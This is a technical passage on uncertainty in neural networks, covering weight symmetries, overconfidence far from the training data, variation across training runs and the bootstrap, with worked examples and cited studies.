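Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their weights, does not change what the network computes. A layer of five neurons has 120 equivalent orderings, and a layer of 100 has about $10^{158}$. Tripling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights triples its output, so dividing its outgoing weight by three cancels the change: $0.9\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = 0.3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(3x)$. If a network has more neurons than necessary, several can together produce the output of one, as in $0.9\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = 0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)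 + 0.4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, and the split between them can vary continuously.

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues these transformations for common architectures. The attention layers of transformers, the architecture behind language models, have a matrix version of the $uv$ problem, because multiplying one set of weights by an invertible matrix can be cancelled out by adjusting another set. For some networks, mathematicians have proved that the known transformations account for all the redundancy, but ReLU networks can have more. For instance, a neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(ax+b)$ with $a = 0$ outputs zero for every $x$ whether $b$ is 0 or −1, yet no swap or rescaling turns one setting into the other.

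Some weight changes leave predictions on the training data the same but alter predictions elsewhere. In the five-point data every input is at least 1, so a neuron computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5 - x)$ outputs zero on all five examples. Its outgoing weight could take any value without changing the training loss, but would affect the prediction at $x = 0$. Søren Hauberg warns in *Bayesian deep learning*, a set of DTU lecture slides from August 2026, that curvature computed from the training data cannot distinguish such changes from those that affect no predictions anywhere, since both look flat.

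### What unlimited data leaves undetermined

According to the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the posterior of a well-behaved model approaches a normal distribution around the true parameters as data accumulates. The posterior's width shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ and the prior stops mattering, so credible and confidence intervals eventually coincide.

The covariance of this normal distribution is the inverse of the Fisher information, the expected curvature of the negative log-likelihood. For the model with slope $uv$, with $x$ measured from its mean, the Fisher information about $u$ and $v$ is

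$$\frac{S}{\sigma^2}\begin{pmatrix} v^2 & uv \\ uv & u^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The determinant of the Fisher information matrix is proportional to $u^2v^2 - (uv)^2 = 0$, so the matrix has no inverse and the theorem, which requires one, does not apply. Moving along the curve $uv = 0.9$ does not change the probability of any data, so the data contains no information about the position on that curve. With unlimited data, the posterior shrinks onto a curve, but its spread along the curve still depends on the prior.

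*On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) studies what remains undetermined in networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. It assumes that such a network can express the true function. The prior on the weights is normal and centred on zero, which affects the best-fitting weights in the same way as adding a penalty on their squares to the loss. The paper's first proposition is that if the posterior settles on a single function, the variance of the predictions vanishes, even though the variance of the weights may not.

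The second proposition is that if a network has exactly as many neurons as the true function needs, its best-fitting weights are unique except for the order of the neurons. The penalty rules out rescaling because only one scale minimises the sum of the squared weights. On the curve $uv = 0.9$, for example, $u^2 + v^2$ is smallest where $u$ and $v$ both have a magnitude of about 0.95.

Rügamer concludes that the posterior shrinks to a set of equally probable points, one for each ordering. This conclusion seems too strong for a prior of fixed width. The balanced scale is more probable under the prior, but other scales fit the data equally well, so an exact posterior should keep some spread along the rescaling curve. If so, the result understates the remaining uncertainty about the weights.

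Rügamer proves that a network with more neurons than necessary can represent the true function only by splitting the necessary neurons or adding neurons that contribute nothing. If a copy's incoming and outgoing weights are the original neuron's multiplied by $\sqrt c$, its contribution is $c$ times the original's, and its sum of squared weights is also $c$ times the original's. When the copies' values of $c$ add up to 1, the function and the penalty stay the same, so all such splits fit the data equally well and have the same prior density.

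The posterior therefore covers a continuous range of splits, even with unlimited data. Equal splits are more probable than unequal ones only because more weight settings lie close to them. When a neuron with five inputs is split in two, each share averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.19, however large the data set.

Rügamer tested these results on data simulated from a network with five inputs and five hidden neurons. The fitted networks had 5, 10, 20 or 40 hidden neurons and were trained on 64 to 16,384 examples. The estimates came from Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that draws a long sequence of parameter settings from the posterior.

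- In the network with five hidden neurons, the variance of the predictions fell towards zero as the data grew, while the total variance of the weights stayed constant. Within a single ordering of the neurons, the variance of the weights vanished as well, so the spread along the rescaling curve that one would expect did not show up.
- Chains rarely moved from one ordering to another, with fewer than one expected switch per chain. A single chain therefore makes the weights look much better determined than they are.
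- In the wider networks, the shares closely followed the predicted distribution, for neurons split among as few as 2 and as many as 14 copies.

These experiments confirm the mathematics in cases that satisfy its assumptions. One of those assumptions is that the network can express the true function exactly. Deeper networks have further redundancies that the theory does not cover. The distribution of the shares also depends on the normal prior.

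Rügamer counts the remaining spread of the weights as epistemic uncertainty, which makes part of epistemic uncertainty impossible to reduce with data. Measures based on predictions do not count this spread, because equivalent weights make the same predictions and so add nothing to the variance of the mean prediction or to the mutual information between the label and the parameters.

### What to compare across refits

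A network with two hidden neurons shows what can go wrong when one compares raw weights. Let it compute

$$f(x) = 0.9\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 0.9\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x),$$

which equals $0.9x$ for every $x$. Suppose a refit finds the same two neurons in the opposite order. The incoming weights, 1 and −1, have each changed by 2, and the outgoing weights by 1.8, although no prediction has changed. Averaging the weights of the two networks gives zero everywhere, so the averaged network predicts zero for every input.

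A small distance between weights can also hide a large change in the function. If $u = 0.01$ and $v = 90$, raising $u$ by just 0.01 doubles the slope. Comparing predictions avoids both problems, as long as the test inputs resemble those the model will be used on. Two networks that agree on the training data may still disagree elsewhere, as the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5 - x)$ showed. *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (2021) points out that, for Bayesian methods, non-identifiability disappears when the unknowns are functions rather than weights.

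Researchers who need to compare weights can first align the networks by matching each neuron in one to the most similar neuron in the other. A common test is to move the weights along a straight line from one trained network to the other and record the loss barrier, which is how far the loss rises along the way. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) notes that a barrier usually separates the raw weights of separately trained networks and often disappears after alignment.

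The evidence for this has limits. According to *BUMP* (2026), an early demonstration called Git Re-Basin worked only with a particular kind of normalisation and in networks 16 to 32 times wider than usual, though later work relaxed these conditions. Reordering neurons was not enough for transformers. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) also allowed invertible matrices, and found paths with little or no barrier between separately trained image transformers and between GPT-2 language models. In larger models, *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) found that simple weight matching performs poorly. Learning the match with an algorithm works much better but leaves a significant barrier, which the paper's own version of the algorithm reduces further.

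A barrier that remains after alignment could mean that the networks differ or that the algorithm missed the best match. Splitting is another problem because a neuron with several partial copies in the other network has no single partner there.

Another approach is to give each neuron a fixed identity before training, for example by setting some of its weights to constants. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can fail when inputs are correlated, because one neuron can take over another's role. For example, a neuron with no connection to one pixel of an image may recover that pixel's brightness from neighbouring pixels. With such inputs, neurons keep the same roles across training runs only if taking over another neuron's role would require much larger weights.

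### Whether parameters matter in themselves

For many applications, only the predictions matter. In the online notebook *Uncertainty for Neural Networks, and Other Large Complicated Models*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi writes that for data-mining purposes "all parameters are nuisance parameters", meaning quantities that the model needs but the analyst does not care about. On this view, variation in a network's weights across refits matters only if it makes the predictions vary too.

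Scientists often fit a regression to learn its coefficients. Tsao argues that even these scientists lose little when correlated predictors have unstable coefficients, because such predictors seldom change separately. Tsao recommends estimating their joint effect. But a cement maker who plans to change one ingredient and hold the others fixed needs that ingredient's own coefficient. In a regression with correlated predictors, an unstable coefficient amounts to an unstable prediction about a case that the data barely covers, whereas swapping two neurons changes no prediction.

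Instability also affects which predictors a scientist selects. In Tsao's simulations, a standard selection procedure chose 21 different sets of predictors across 100 data sets and found the correct set 14 times. Keeping or dropping correlated predictors together raised the number of correct selections to 45 and usually reduced the measure of fit by less than 1%. This approach cannot find the correct set when only one of two correlated predictors belongs in the model.

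Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what the parts of a network do, can study the weights of one trained model whether or not a refit would reproduce them. But a finding about the twelfth neuron of a layer need not hold for the twelfth neuron after retraining, since the same feature may have moved elsewhere or split among several neurons. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) shows that reordering neurons makes the posterior distributions within a layer identical, so the full posterior assigns no particular role to any one neuron. Claims about features are more likely to carry over to other training runs than claims about numbered neurons.

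Model merging, which combines trained networks by averaging their weights, requires the weights to correspond, as the two-neuron example showed. Some methods for training a network on one task after another estimate how important each weight was to the first task, then restrict changes to the important ones. Rügamer found that redundant neurons inflated these estimates about sevenfold in a simulated example. Correcting for the redundancy reduced the error on the second task.

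## Why uncertainty grows far from the training data

The five-point line has a slope of 1.03 when refitted without (4, 4), and 0.80 when refitted without (5, 6). At $x = 3$, in the middle of the data, these two lines predict 4.3 and 3.9. At $x = 20$ they predict 21.7 and 17.5, because an error in the slope changes a prediction more the further it is from the data.

### From parameters to predictions

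A similar calculation works for any model whose predictions change smoothly with its parameters. Near the fitted values $\hat\theta$, a small change in the parameters shifts the prediction by about

$$f(x,\theta) - f(x,\hat\theta) \approx d(x)^\top(\theta-\hat\theta),$$

where $d(x)$ is the gradient, the list of derivatives of this prediction with respect to each parameter. If the parameters have covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the variance of this weighted sum is

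$$\mathrm{Var}\big(f(x)\big) \approx d(x)^\top\,\Sigma\,d(x).$$

Statisticians call this the delta method. The variance is large when the prediction depends strongly on combinations of parameters that the data constrains only weakly. The method is exact for a straight line but approximate for a network, and the approximation gets worse as the plausible parameters spread further from the fitted ones.

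The prediction $a + bx$ has the gradient $(1, x)$. The covariance matrix of the intercept and slope is the noise variance, 0.633, times the inverse of the Hessian:

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 0.697 & -0.190 \\ -0.190 & 0.063 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}\big(f(x)\big) = 0.697 - 0.380\,x + 0.0633\,x^2.$$

This again gives a standard error of 0.36 at $x = 3$. At $x = 20$ the variance is 18.4 and the standard error is 4.29, twelve times larger.

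The negative entries in the matrix mean that a line with a steeper slope tends to have a lower intercept, so the two errors mostly cancel in the middle of the data. Ignoring these entries would give a standard error of 1.13 at $x = 3$, three times too large, and would put the lowest uncertainty at $x = 0$, where there is no data.

These calculations assume that the relationship stays linear beyond the data. With a hundred times as many points at the same five inputs and the same scatter, the standard error at $x = 20$ would fall from 4.29 to 0.43, even though none of the new points lies beyond $x = 5$. Data between 1 and 5 count as evidence about 20 because the calculation uses the same line for both.

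Other formulas connect them differently. We could predict the average outcome everywhere, or add a squared term to the line to get a parabola:

| Model | Sum of squared differences | Prediction at $x=3$ | Standard error | Prediction at $x=20$ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 10.00 | 4.0 | 0.71 | 4.0 | 0.71 |
| Line | 1.90 | 4.0 | 0.36 | 19.3 | 4.29 |
| Parabola | 1.83 | 4.1 | 0.67 | −1.2 | 73.5 |

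The line and the parabola fit the data about equally well, but their predictions differ by only 0.1 at $x = 3$ and by more than 20 at $x = 20$. The line's standard error of 4.29 does not include this difference. The average has the same standard error at every $x$, so whether uncertainty grows with distance from the data also depends on the form of the model.

### Why a single classifier becomes certain

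A two-class classifier usually turns a score $s$ into a probability with the logistic function $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. A score of 0 gives 50%, and a score of 10 gives 99.995%. The Bradley–Terry model uses the same function to turn score differences into winning chances.

A hidden neuron in a ReLU network is off when it outputs zero and on otherwise. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The network therefore divides the input space into a finite number of regions, each with its own linear function and constant.

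Multiplying an input by a growing factor $\alpha$ moves the point outward in a straight line. The point crosses a few boundaries, then enters a region that it never leaves. There, the score rises or falls at a constant rate, so the confidence tends to 100%. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for almost every input and any number of classes, on the mild condition that no two classes have scores with identical slopes in the same region. Temperature scaling, a common remedy for overconfidence, divides all the scores by a constant, so the confidence rises more slowly but still tends to 100%.

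A radial basis function network behaves differently. Each of its features measures how close the input is to one training example and fades to zero with distance. Hein and colleagues show that far from all the examples, the classes' scores become equal, and so do their probabilities.

The theorem for ReLU networks requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values have a maximum. The paper proposes training the network on images to give low confidence on random noise and on the most misleading variations of that noise. This training reduced confidence on noise and on images from some unrelated data sets, with little effect on accuracy.

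### Averaging over the weights

*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) studies what happens when the weights have a normal distribution instead of a single value. The score is then approximately normal by the delta method, with mean $m$ and variance $v = d^\top\Sigma d$. The predicted probability is the average of $\sigma(s)$ over this distribution.

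That average has no exact formula, but a good approximation exists. The logistic function looks much like $\Phi(\sqrt{\pi/8}\,s)$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. The factor $\sqrt{\pi/8}$ gives the two curves the same slope at zero. If $Z$ is a standard normal variable independent of the score, the average of $\Phi(\sqrt{\pi/8}\,s)$ is the probability that $Z - \sqrt{\pi/8}\,s$ is negative. This difference is itself normal, with mean $-\sqrt{\pi/8}\,m$ and variance $1 + \pi v/8$. Working out the probability and converting back to the logistic function gives

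$$p \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right).$$

Parameter uncertainty thus pulls the probability towards 50% but not past it, so the predicted class stays the same. This makes the method easy to add to a trained network.

Far from the data, the mean score grows in proportion to $\alpha$. So does the gradient, and with it the standard deviation of the score. Write $m = p_0\alpha$ and $\sqrt v = q_0\alpha$. Then

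$$\frac{p_0\,\alpha}{\sqrt{1+\pi q_0^2\alpha^2/8}} \;\longrightarrow\; \sqrt{\frac{8}{\pi}}\;\frac{p_0}{q_0} \approx 1.6\,\frac{p_0}{q_0} \qquad\text{as } \alpha\to\infty.$$

If the mean and standard deviation grow at the same rate, the confidence levels off at $\sigma(1.6)$, or about 0.83. It levels off at 0.69 if the standard deviation grows twice as fast as the mean, and at 0.96 if the standard deviation grows half as fast.

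Far from the training data, almost every plausible network gives one class a probability near 1, but the class differs between networks. The averaged probability of a class is then close to the share of networks that predict it. If the scores are normally distributed with a mean one standard deviation above zero, that share is 84% for the positive class, so the approximate limit of 0.83 is close to the exact limit of 0.84.

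Kristiadi and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the confidence far from the data. A normal distribution over the weights of the last layer is enough to keep the bound below 100%, with all the earlier layers fixed. The bound is

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt{\pi\lambda_{\min}/8}}\right),$$

where $\mu$ is the vector of mean weights in the last layer and $\lambda_{\min}$ is their variance in the direction that the data determines best. With plenty of data $\lambda_{\min}$ is tiny and the bound is close to 100%, so it may offer little protection in practice. As with the straight line, more data in the familiar region lowers the uncertainty everywhere. A wider prior on the weights reduces confidence far away, but also reduces it on familiar inputs.

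### Restoring full uncertainty

A limit of 0.83 is still high for an input that resembles nothing in the training data. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) attributes this overconfidence to the network's finite number of neurons. Beyond the outermost boundary, no neuron switches on or off, so none of the plausible functions near the trained one can bend there.

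They therefore add an infinite series of random ReLU features whose switching points continue outward forever. With one input, a feature that switches on at $c$ contributes a random multiple of $x - c$ to every prediction beyond $c$. Adding up the variances of all the features between 0 and $x$ gives

$$\int_0^x \tau^2 (x-c)^2\,dc = \frac{\tau^2x^3}{3},$$

where $\tau^2$ sets the size of the random multiples. The variance now grows with the cube of the distance instead of the square. The mean score still grows in proportion to $\alpha$, but the standard deviation grows with $\alpha^{1.5}$, so their ratio shrinks towards zero. The confidence falls to 50% with two classes and to $1/C$ with $C$ classes. The added features have a mean of zero and almost no variance near the centre of the data, so they hardly affect familiar predictions.

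This guarantee applies to inputs extremely far from the training data, and most unfamiliar inputs are much closer. In image tests, the extension also placed random features on the network's hidden layers, so distance depended on the network's own features as well as the pixels. The researchers set a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images and measured the share of unfamiliar images it also accepted. For a network trained on handwritten digits, with uncertainty only in its last layer, the extension cut this share from 24.8% to 3.6%. For one trained on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the share fell only from 69.5% to 63.0%. Both results come from a version the researchers had tuned with noise images, and this tuning made its probabilities slightly less accurate on familiar data.

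A Gaussian process offers another way to make uncertainty depend on distance. It puts a probability distribution directly on functions by specifying how strongly the outputs at any two inputs are related. The usual choice makes this relation, the covariance $k(x,x')$, fade to zero as the inputs move apart. After training, the variance at a new input $x_*$ is

$$k(x_*,x_*) - k_*^\top\,(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}\,k_*,$$

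where $k_*$ lists the covariances between the new input and the training inputs, $K$ holds those among the training inputs, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. The second term is the reduction in variance due to the data. Far from every training input $k_*$ vanishes, so the prediction returns to the prior mean and the variance to its prior value.

Suppose a Gaussian process has prior variance 1 and covariance $e^{-(x-x')^2/2}$, and we observe one outcome without noise. At a distance $\delta$ from that point, the variance is $1 - e^{-\delta^2}$, which is 0.22 at a distance of 0.5, 0.63 at 1 and 0.98 at 2. The variance levels off where the data no longer has any real effect, while the straight line's uncertainty keeps growing. The analyst's choice of covariance determines both the distance at which this happens and the level the variance reaches. If the true function is a repeating wave,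 this process will not continue the wave beyond the data.

### Tests outside the training range

*Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (Grogan, Dhulipala and colleagues, 2025) compares several methods on a problem with a known answer. A turbulence closure is a formula for the effect of swirling motions that a fluid simulation cannot calculate directly. The researchers trained models to reproduce the three outputs of an existing closure from its two inputs, which measure how fast the fluid stretches and rotates.

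The comparison included a deep ensemble of 40 small networks with 963 parameters each. Variational inference fitted a normal distribution to the weights of one network, and Monte Carlo dropout switched off random neurons each time it made a prediction. The other two methods were a Gaussian process and an approximation to it that needs less computation and summarises the data with 1,000 points.

When the training data covered the full range of inputs, the root mean squared error was 0.0005 for the ensemble and 0.00002 for the exact Gaussian process. The researchers then split the range where $D$, a quantity in the closure, changes sign and the formula changes form. They trained on one side and tested on the other as well.

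| Method | Error, trained on $D \ge 0$ | Miscalibration | Log score (millions) | Error, trained on $D \le 0$ | Miscalibration | Log score (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.038 | 0.14 | −5.9 | 0.041 | 0.12 | −5.5 |
| Variational inference | 0.028 | 0.11 | −2.8 | 0.082 | 0.13 | −2.0 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.043 | 0.49 | 1,174 | 0.059 | 0.44 | 22,610 |
| Exact Gaussian process | 0.018 | 0.36 | −3.6 | 0.028 | 0.29 | −4.4 |
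| Approximate Gaussian process | 0.021 | 0.29 | −4.1 | 0.059 | 0.14 | 8.8 |

Miscalibration is zero when prediction intervals at every confidence level contain the true value at the stated rate. The log score is the negative log-likelihood, which is higher (worse) when a method gives the true value a low probability. Errors were about 80 times as large as with full training data for the ensemble, and about 800 times as large for the exact Gaussian process.

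When trained on $D \ge 0$, every method became more uncertain outside that region. But the ensemble and variational inference were still overconfident there, and dropout gave almost no uncertainty. The paper lists a dropout rate of 0.1%, which would leave every neuron on for most predictions in a network with 60 hidden neurons. If that figure is right, this is a poor test of dropout in general.

The best method depends on the measure. The exact Gaussian process had the lowest errors in both cases, but its intervals were often too wide where its errors were small. When trained on $D \le 0$, every method except the ensemble gave uncertainty that mostly grew with distance from the training data. The largest errors did not occur at the furthest point, and the ensemble's disagreement matched their location better, although the ensemble was still overconfident just beyond the edge of the training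 data. Variational inference had the lowest error of the three network methods in the first case and the highest in the second. Grogan and colleagues attribute this change to its random starting point. Small differences in the table therefore deserve little weight.

In some applications, a network's predictions affect its later inputs. *Uncertainty Quantification of a Machine Learning Subgrid-Scale Parameterization for Atmospheric Gravity Waves* (Mansfield and Sheshadri, 2024) examines one such case in a climate model. Gravity waves form when wind meets a disturbance such as a mountain or a storm, and they slow or speed up the winds where they break. Many are too small for a climate model to resolve, so the model uses a separate scheme to estimate their drag.

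The researchers trained 30 networks to imitate an existing physics-based scheme, using the same year of simulated data but different random seeds. On 20 further years of stored data, the networks mostly agreed with each other and with the original scheme. They disagreed more when their errors were larger, but the disagreement was usually smaller than the error. The researchers then ran the climate model for 20 years with each network in place of the scheme. In these runs, a small error in the drag changed the winds, and the changed winds became the network's next inputs.

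The largest effects were on the quasi-biennial oscillation, in which winds high above the equator switch between easterly and westerly over a cycle of about 28 months. One year covers only part of a cycle, so the networks also had to generalise to the other phase. The simulated period varied from cycle to cycle with a standard deviation of 2.0 months under the original scheme and 3.8 months with the networks. Subtracting the variances gives a standard deviation of 3.25 months due to the networks' parameters, about twice the 1.5 months that the same researchers had earlier estimated for the parameters of the physics-based scheme. The polar vortex, a ring of strong winds around each pole in winter, showed no clear change.

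The uncertainty is probably larger than 3.25 months, since all 30 networks learned from the same year of data. The networks also weakened the oscillation, from an average of 28.3 to 25.9 metres per second, and the spread among them cannot show an error they share. However, feedback does not always make a network unstable. Mansfield and Sheshadri report that an earlier network of the same design remained stable in a simulation with four times as much carbon dioxide, and reproduced the changes that the original scheme gave.

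### Unfamiliar sentences and voices

Language has no single input to increase from 3 to 20, but a sentence made of ordinary words can still be unfamiliar if it combines them in a way that is rare in the training data.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every run started from the same pretrained BERT and used the same examples, differing only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. On the standard test, the runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of runs agreed on 93% of the labels on average.

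A second test contained pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". The second sentence does not follow from the first, but a model that relies on shared words will predict that it does. Across the 100 runs, accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%. The training data contained too few such pairs to determine whether the model should rely on shared words or grammar, just as the data in the two-thermometer example hardly distinguished $x$ from $z$. Accuracy on most other kinds of sentence in the test was consistent across runs.

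According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later researchers found that the runs using grammar and those relying on shared words lie in separate low-loss regions of parameter space. A normal distribution centred on one run would probably miss the other kind of solution.

Newer models show the same pattern. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech-recognition model built on a two-billion-parameter language model. They trained it on 460 hours of clear audiobook recordings, six times with different random seeds. The six runs' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobook recordings, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. The run that did best on audiobooks did worst on Common Voice. With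 an eight-billion-parameter model and three seeds, the spreads were 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 on Common Voice. Three runs will usually span a narrower range than six, so the smaller spread on Common Voice does not establish that larger models are more stable.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, looked for the cause in transformers small enough to train 278 times. The training text consisted of statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, but never gave their coordinates. The researchers then taught each model to calculate angles between lines joining cities, using examples whose four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test mixed cities from both groups.

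The models' final pretraining losses were all within a 5% band, and the median model answered 89% of new questions of the familiar kind correctly. Accuracy on mixed questions, however, ranged from 7% to 50%. Only two of the 27 models with the lowest pretraining loss were among the 15 that did best on mixed questions, so choosing a model by its loss would have been little better than choosing at random.

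To test whether the models' internal maps of the cities caused the difference, the researchers gave the true coordinates to a separately built version of the models. Average accuracy on mixed questions rose from 17% to 90%. Giving each city another city's coordinates left accuracy at 17%. This is good evidence that an accurate map is enough for the models to generalise in this artificial world. In the much larger Pythia models, transferring the internal representations of a strong model to a weak one also helped, but less.

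Disagreement can also increase within ordinary text, wherever training examples are scarce. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that separately trained language models assign to the next word. The models' predictions converged faster and more reliably for frequent words than for rare ones.

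### When the uncertainty does not rise

Unfamiliar inputs can also lie in a gap between two clusters of training data. Grogan and colleagues illustrate this by fitting a flexible model to a sine curve with no data between 4 and 6. The model's uncertainty peaks in the middle of the gap. By contrast, a straight line fitted to two points at $x = 1$ and two at $x = 5$ has its lowest standard error at $x = 3$, in the middle of the gap.

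The delta method can make the same mistake for a ReLU network. Where no neuron switches, every entry of the gradient $d(x)$ changes linearly with $x$, so the variance $d^\top\Sigma d$ is either constant or a parabola that opens upward, and its maximum over any interval is at an endpoint. If the trained network has no switching point inside the gap, the estimated uncertainty there never exceeds that at the more uncertain edge, however wide the gap is. Other networks that fit the data equally well may bend inside the gap, but an approximation built around one network leaves them out. An ensemble can include them if its members bend in different places.

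Uncertainty can also stay low because the network maps an unfamiliar input onto familiar features. If only the last layer has uncertain weights, the variance of the score is $\phi^\top\Sigma\phi$, where $\phi$ lists the outputs of the previous layer and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the last layer's weights. Two inputs with the same $\phi$ therefore get the same variance, no matter how different they are.

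Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) give an example using handwritten digits in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. The corner pixels are black, with a value of zero, in every training image, so the weights attached to them never affect predictions on those images. Standard training includes a small penalty on large weights, which pushes these weights to zero. Bright corners in a later image then change neither the network's prediction nor its last-layer uncertainty. That is helpful if the brightness is a camera fault but harmful if it carries information, and the training images give no evidence either way.

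In a full Bayesian treatment, the weights on the corner pixels have the same posterior as prior, because the training data contains no information about them. Each plausible network therefore multiplies the bright corner pixels by a different random number. This spreads out the predictions, as one would want for an unfamiliar input, but it can also make their average less accurate.

In a linear model the random effects would cancel out, because they are positive as often as negative, but ReLU neurons set the negative ones to zero. If a weight $w$ has a standard normal prior and the pixel has value $x$, the average of $\mathrm{ReLU}(wx)$ is $0.4\,|x|$, not zero, so bright corners shift the signal that reaches the next layer. Corner pixels are the simplest case, but the same problem arises with any combination of inputs that is constant throughout the training data.

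Izmailov and colleagues measured the effect with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which takes a lot of computation but samples from the posterior much more accurately than the usual approximations. On ordinary test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the Bayesian average was over five percentage points more accurate than a single trained network. On heavily pixelated versions, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the single network. The Bayesian average also did worse on many kinds of added noise, and by nearly 20 points when a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits was tested on house numbers. On photographs from a different collection, however, the Bayesian average beat the single network but lost to an ensemble of ten networks.

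These losses are consistent with a posterior that was correct given its assumptions. The prior gave a weight on a corner pixel the same chance of being large as any other weight, and the data could not correct it. The researchers' remedy is a prior that gives low variance to first-layer weights along directions in which the training images never vary, which improved accuracy under many of the shifts. But this prior assumes that those directions don't matter, so it also removes much of the disagreement that would have warned a user if they did matter.

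## Refitting the model on resampled data

Least squares has a formula for the standard error of a slope, but most models have no such formula for their parameters or predictions. Efron (1979) proposed the bootstrap in *Bootstrap Methods* as a substitute that works for a wide range of models.

### Sampling from the sample

The basic procedure has three steps:

1. Draw $n$ examples at random from the $n$ training examples, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
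2. Refit the model on this new data set by the same recipe, and record the quantity of interest, such as a slope or a prediction.
3. Repeat many times, and use the spread of the recorded values as an estimate of the spread that new training sets would give.

The reasoning behind the bootstrap is called the plug-in principle. We want to know how an estimate varies across samples from an unknown distribution $F$. The bootstrap replaces $F$ with an approximation, the empirical distribution $\hat F$, which gives each of the $n$ observed examples probability $1/n$. Sampling from $\hat F$ means drawing examples from the data with replacement.

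In simple cases, we can calculate the variance across resamples by hand. If a share $\bar x$ of $n$ coin tosses came up heads, each resampled toss is heads with probability $\bar x$. The variance of the resampled share is therefore $\bar x(1-\bar x)/n$, which is the textbook estimate.

The refitted slopes scatter around the original estimate rather than the true value. If an unlucky sample made the original slope too low, the bootstrap slopes will centre on roughly the same low value. Only their spread is informative, as an estimate of how much the slope would vary if the model were fitted to new samples from the same population.

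The chance that a bootstrap sample from a data set of $n$ examples omits a given example is $(1-1/n)^n$, which approaches $1/e$, or about 37%, as the data set grows. For five examples it is 33%.

With $B$ refits, the estimated standard deviation has a relative random error of roughly $1/\sqrt{2B}$, or 5% for 200 refits. Estimating the ends of a 95% interval takes more refits. Efron reported that 100 refits of a small classifier cost about 40 cents on Stanford's computer.

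### Every bootstrap sample of five points

Five points have only $5^5 = 3{,}125$ possible bootstrap samples, so we can calculate the standard deviation of the slope exactly. Five of the samples repeat a single point and have no slope. Across the other 3,120, the standard deviation is 0.33, compared with a standard error of 0.25 from the textbook formula.

This version, called the pairs bootstrap, resamples whole examples, keeping each input with its outcome. For regression, Efron used the residual bootstrap, which keeps the inputs fixed and adds a randomly drawn residual to each point on the fitted line. The variance of the residuals is $1.90/5 = 0.38$, so the residual bootstrap gives a standard error of $\sqrt{0.38/10} = 0.19$. The textbook formula gives a larger value, 0.25, because it divides 1.90 by 3 instead of 5.

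The jackknife is older than the bootstrap and leaves out one example at a time. If $b_{(i)}$ is the slope without example $i$ and $\bar b$ is the average of these slopes, the squared standard error is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{se}}^2 = \frac{n-1}{n}\sum_i \big(b_{(i)}-\bar b\big)^2.$$

The jackknife multiplies the sum by almost 1, rather than dividing it by about $n$ as an ordinary variance would, because data sets that differ by one example vary far less than independent samples do. The leave-one-out slopes found earlier (0.80, 0.89, 0.90, 1.03 and 0.80) give a standard error of 0.17.

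| Method | Standard error of the slope |
|---|---|
| Textbook formula | 0.25 |
| Pairs bootstrap | 0.33 |
| Residual bootstrap | 0.19 |
| Jackknife | 0.17 |
| Infinitesimal jackknife | 0.11 |

Five points are too few to trust any of these figures. Fitting a line to them leaves three degrees of freedom, so a 95% confidence interval for the slope's true standard error runs from 0.14 to 0.94, even if the noise is exactly normal. In the jackknife, the slope refitted without (4, 4) contributes 60% of the sum of squares, so a different outcome at that point could greatly change the estimated standard error.

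The pairs bootstrap has its own weakness. Just under a tenth of its samples contain only two different points, but these samples account for almost 60% of the bootstrap variance. The line through two points can have an extreme slope, such as −1 for (3, 5) and (4, 4) or 2 for (2, 3) and (3, 5).

### Variants for other kinds of data and estimate

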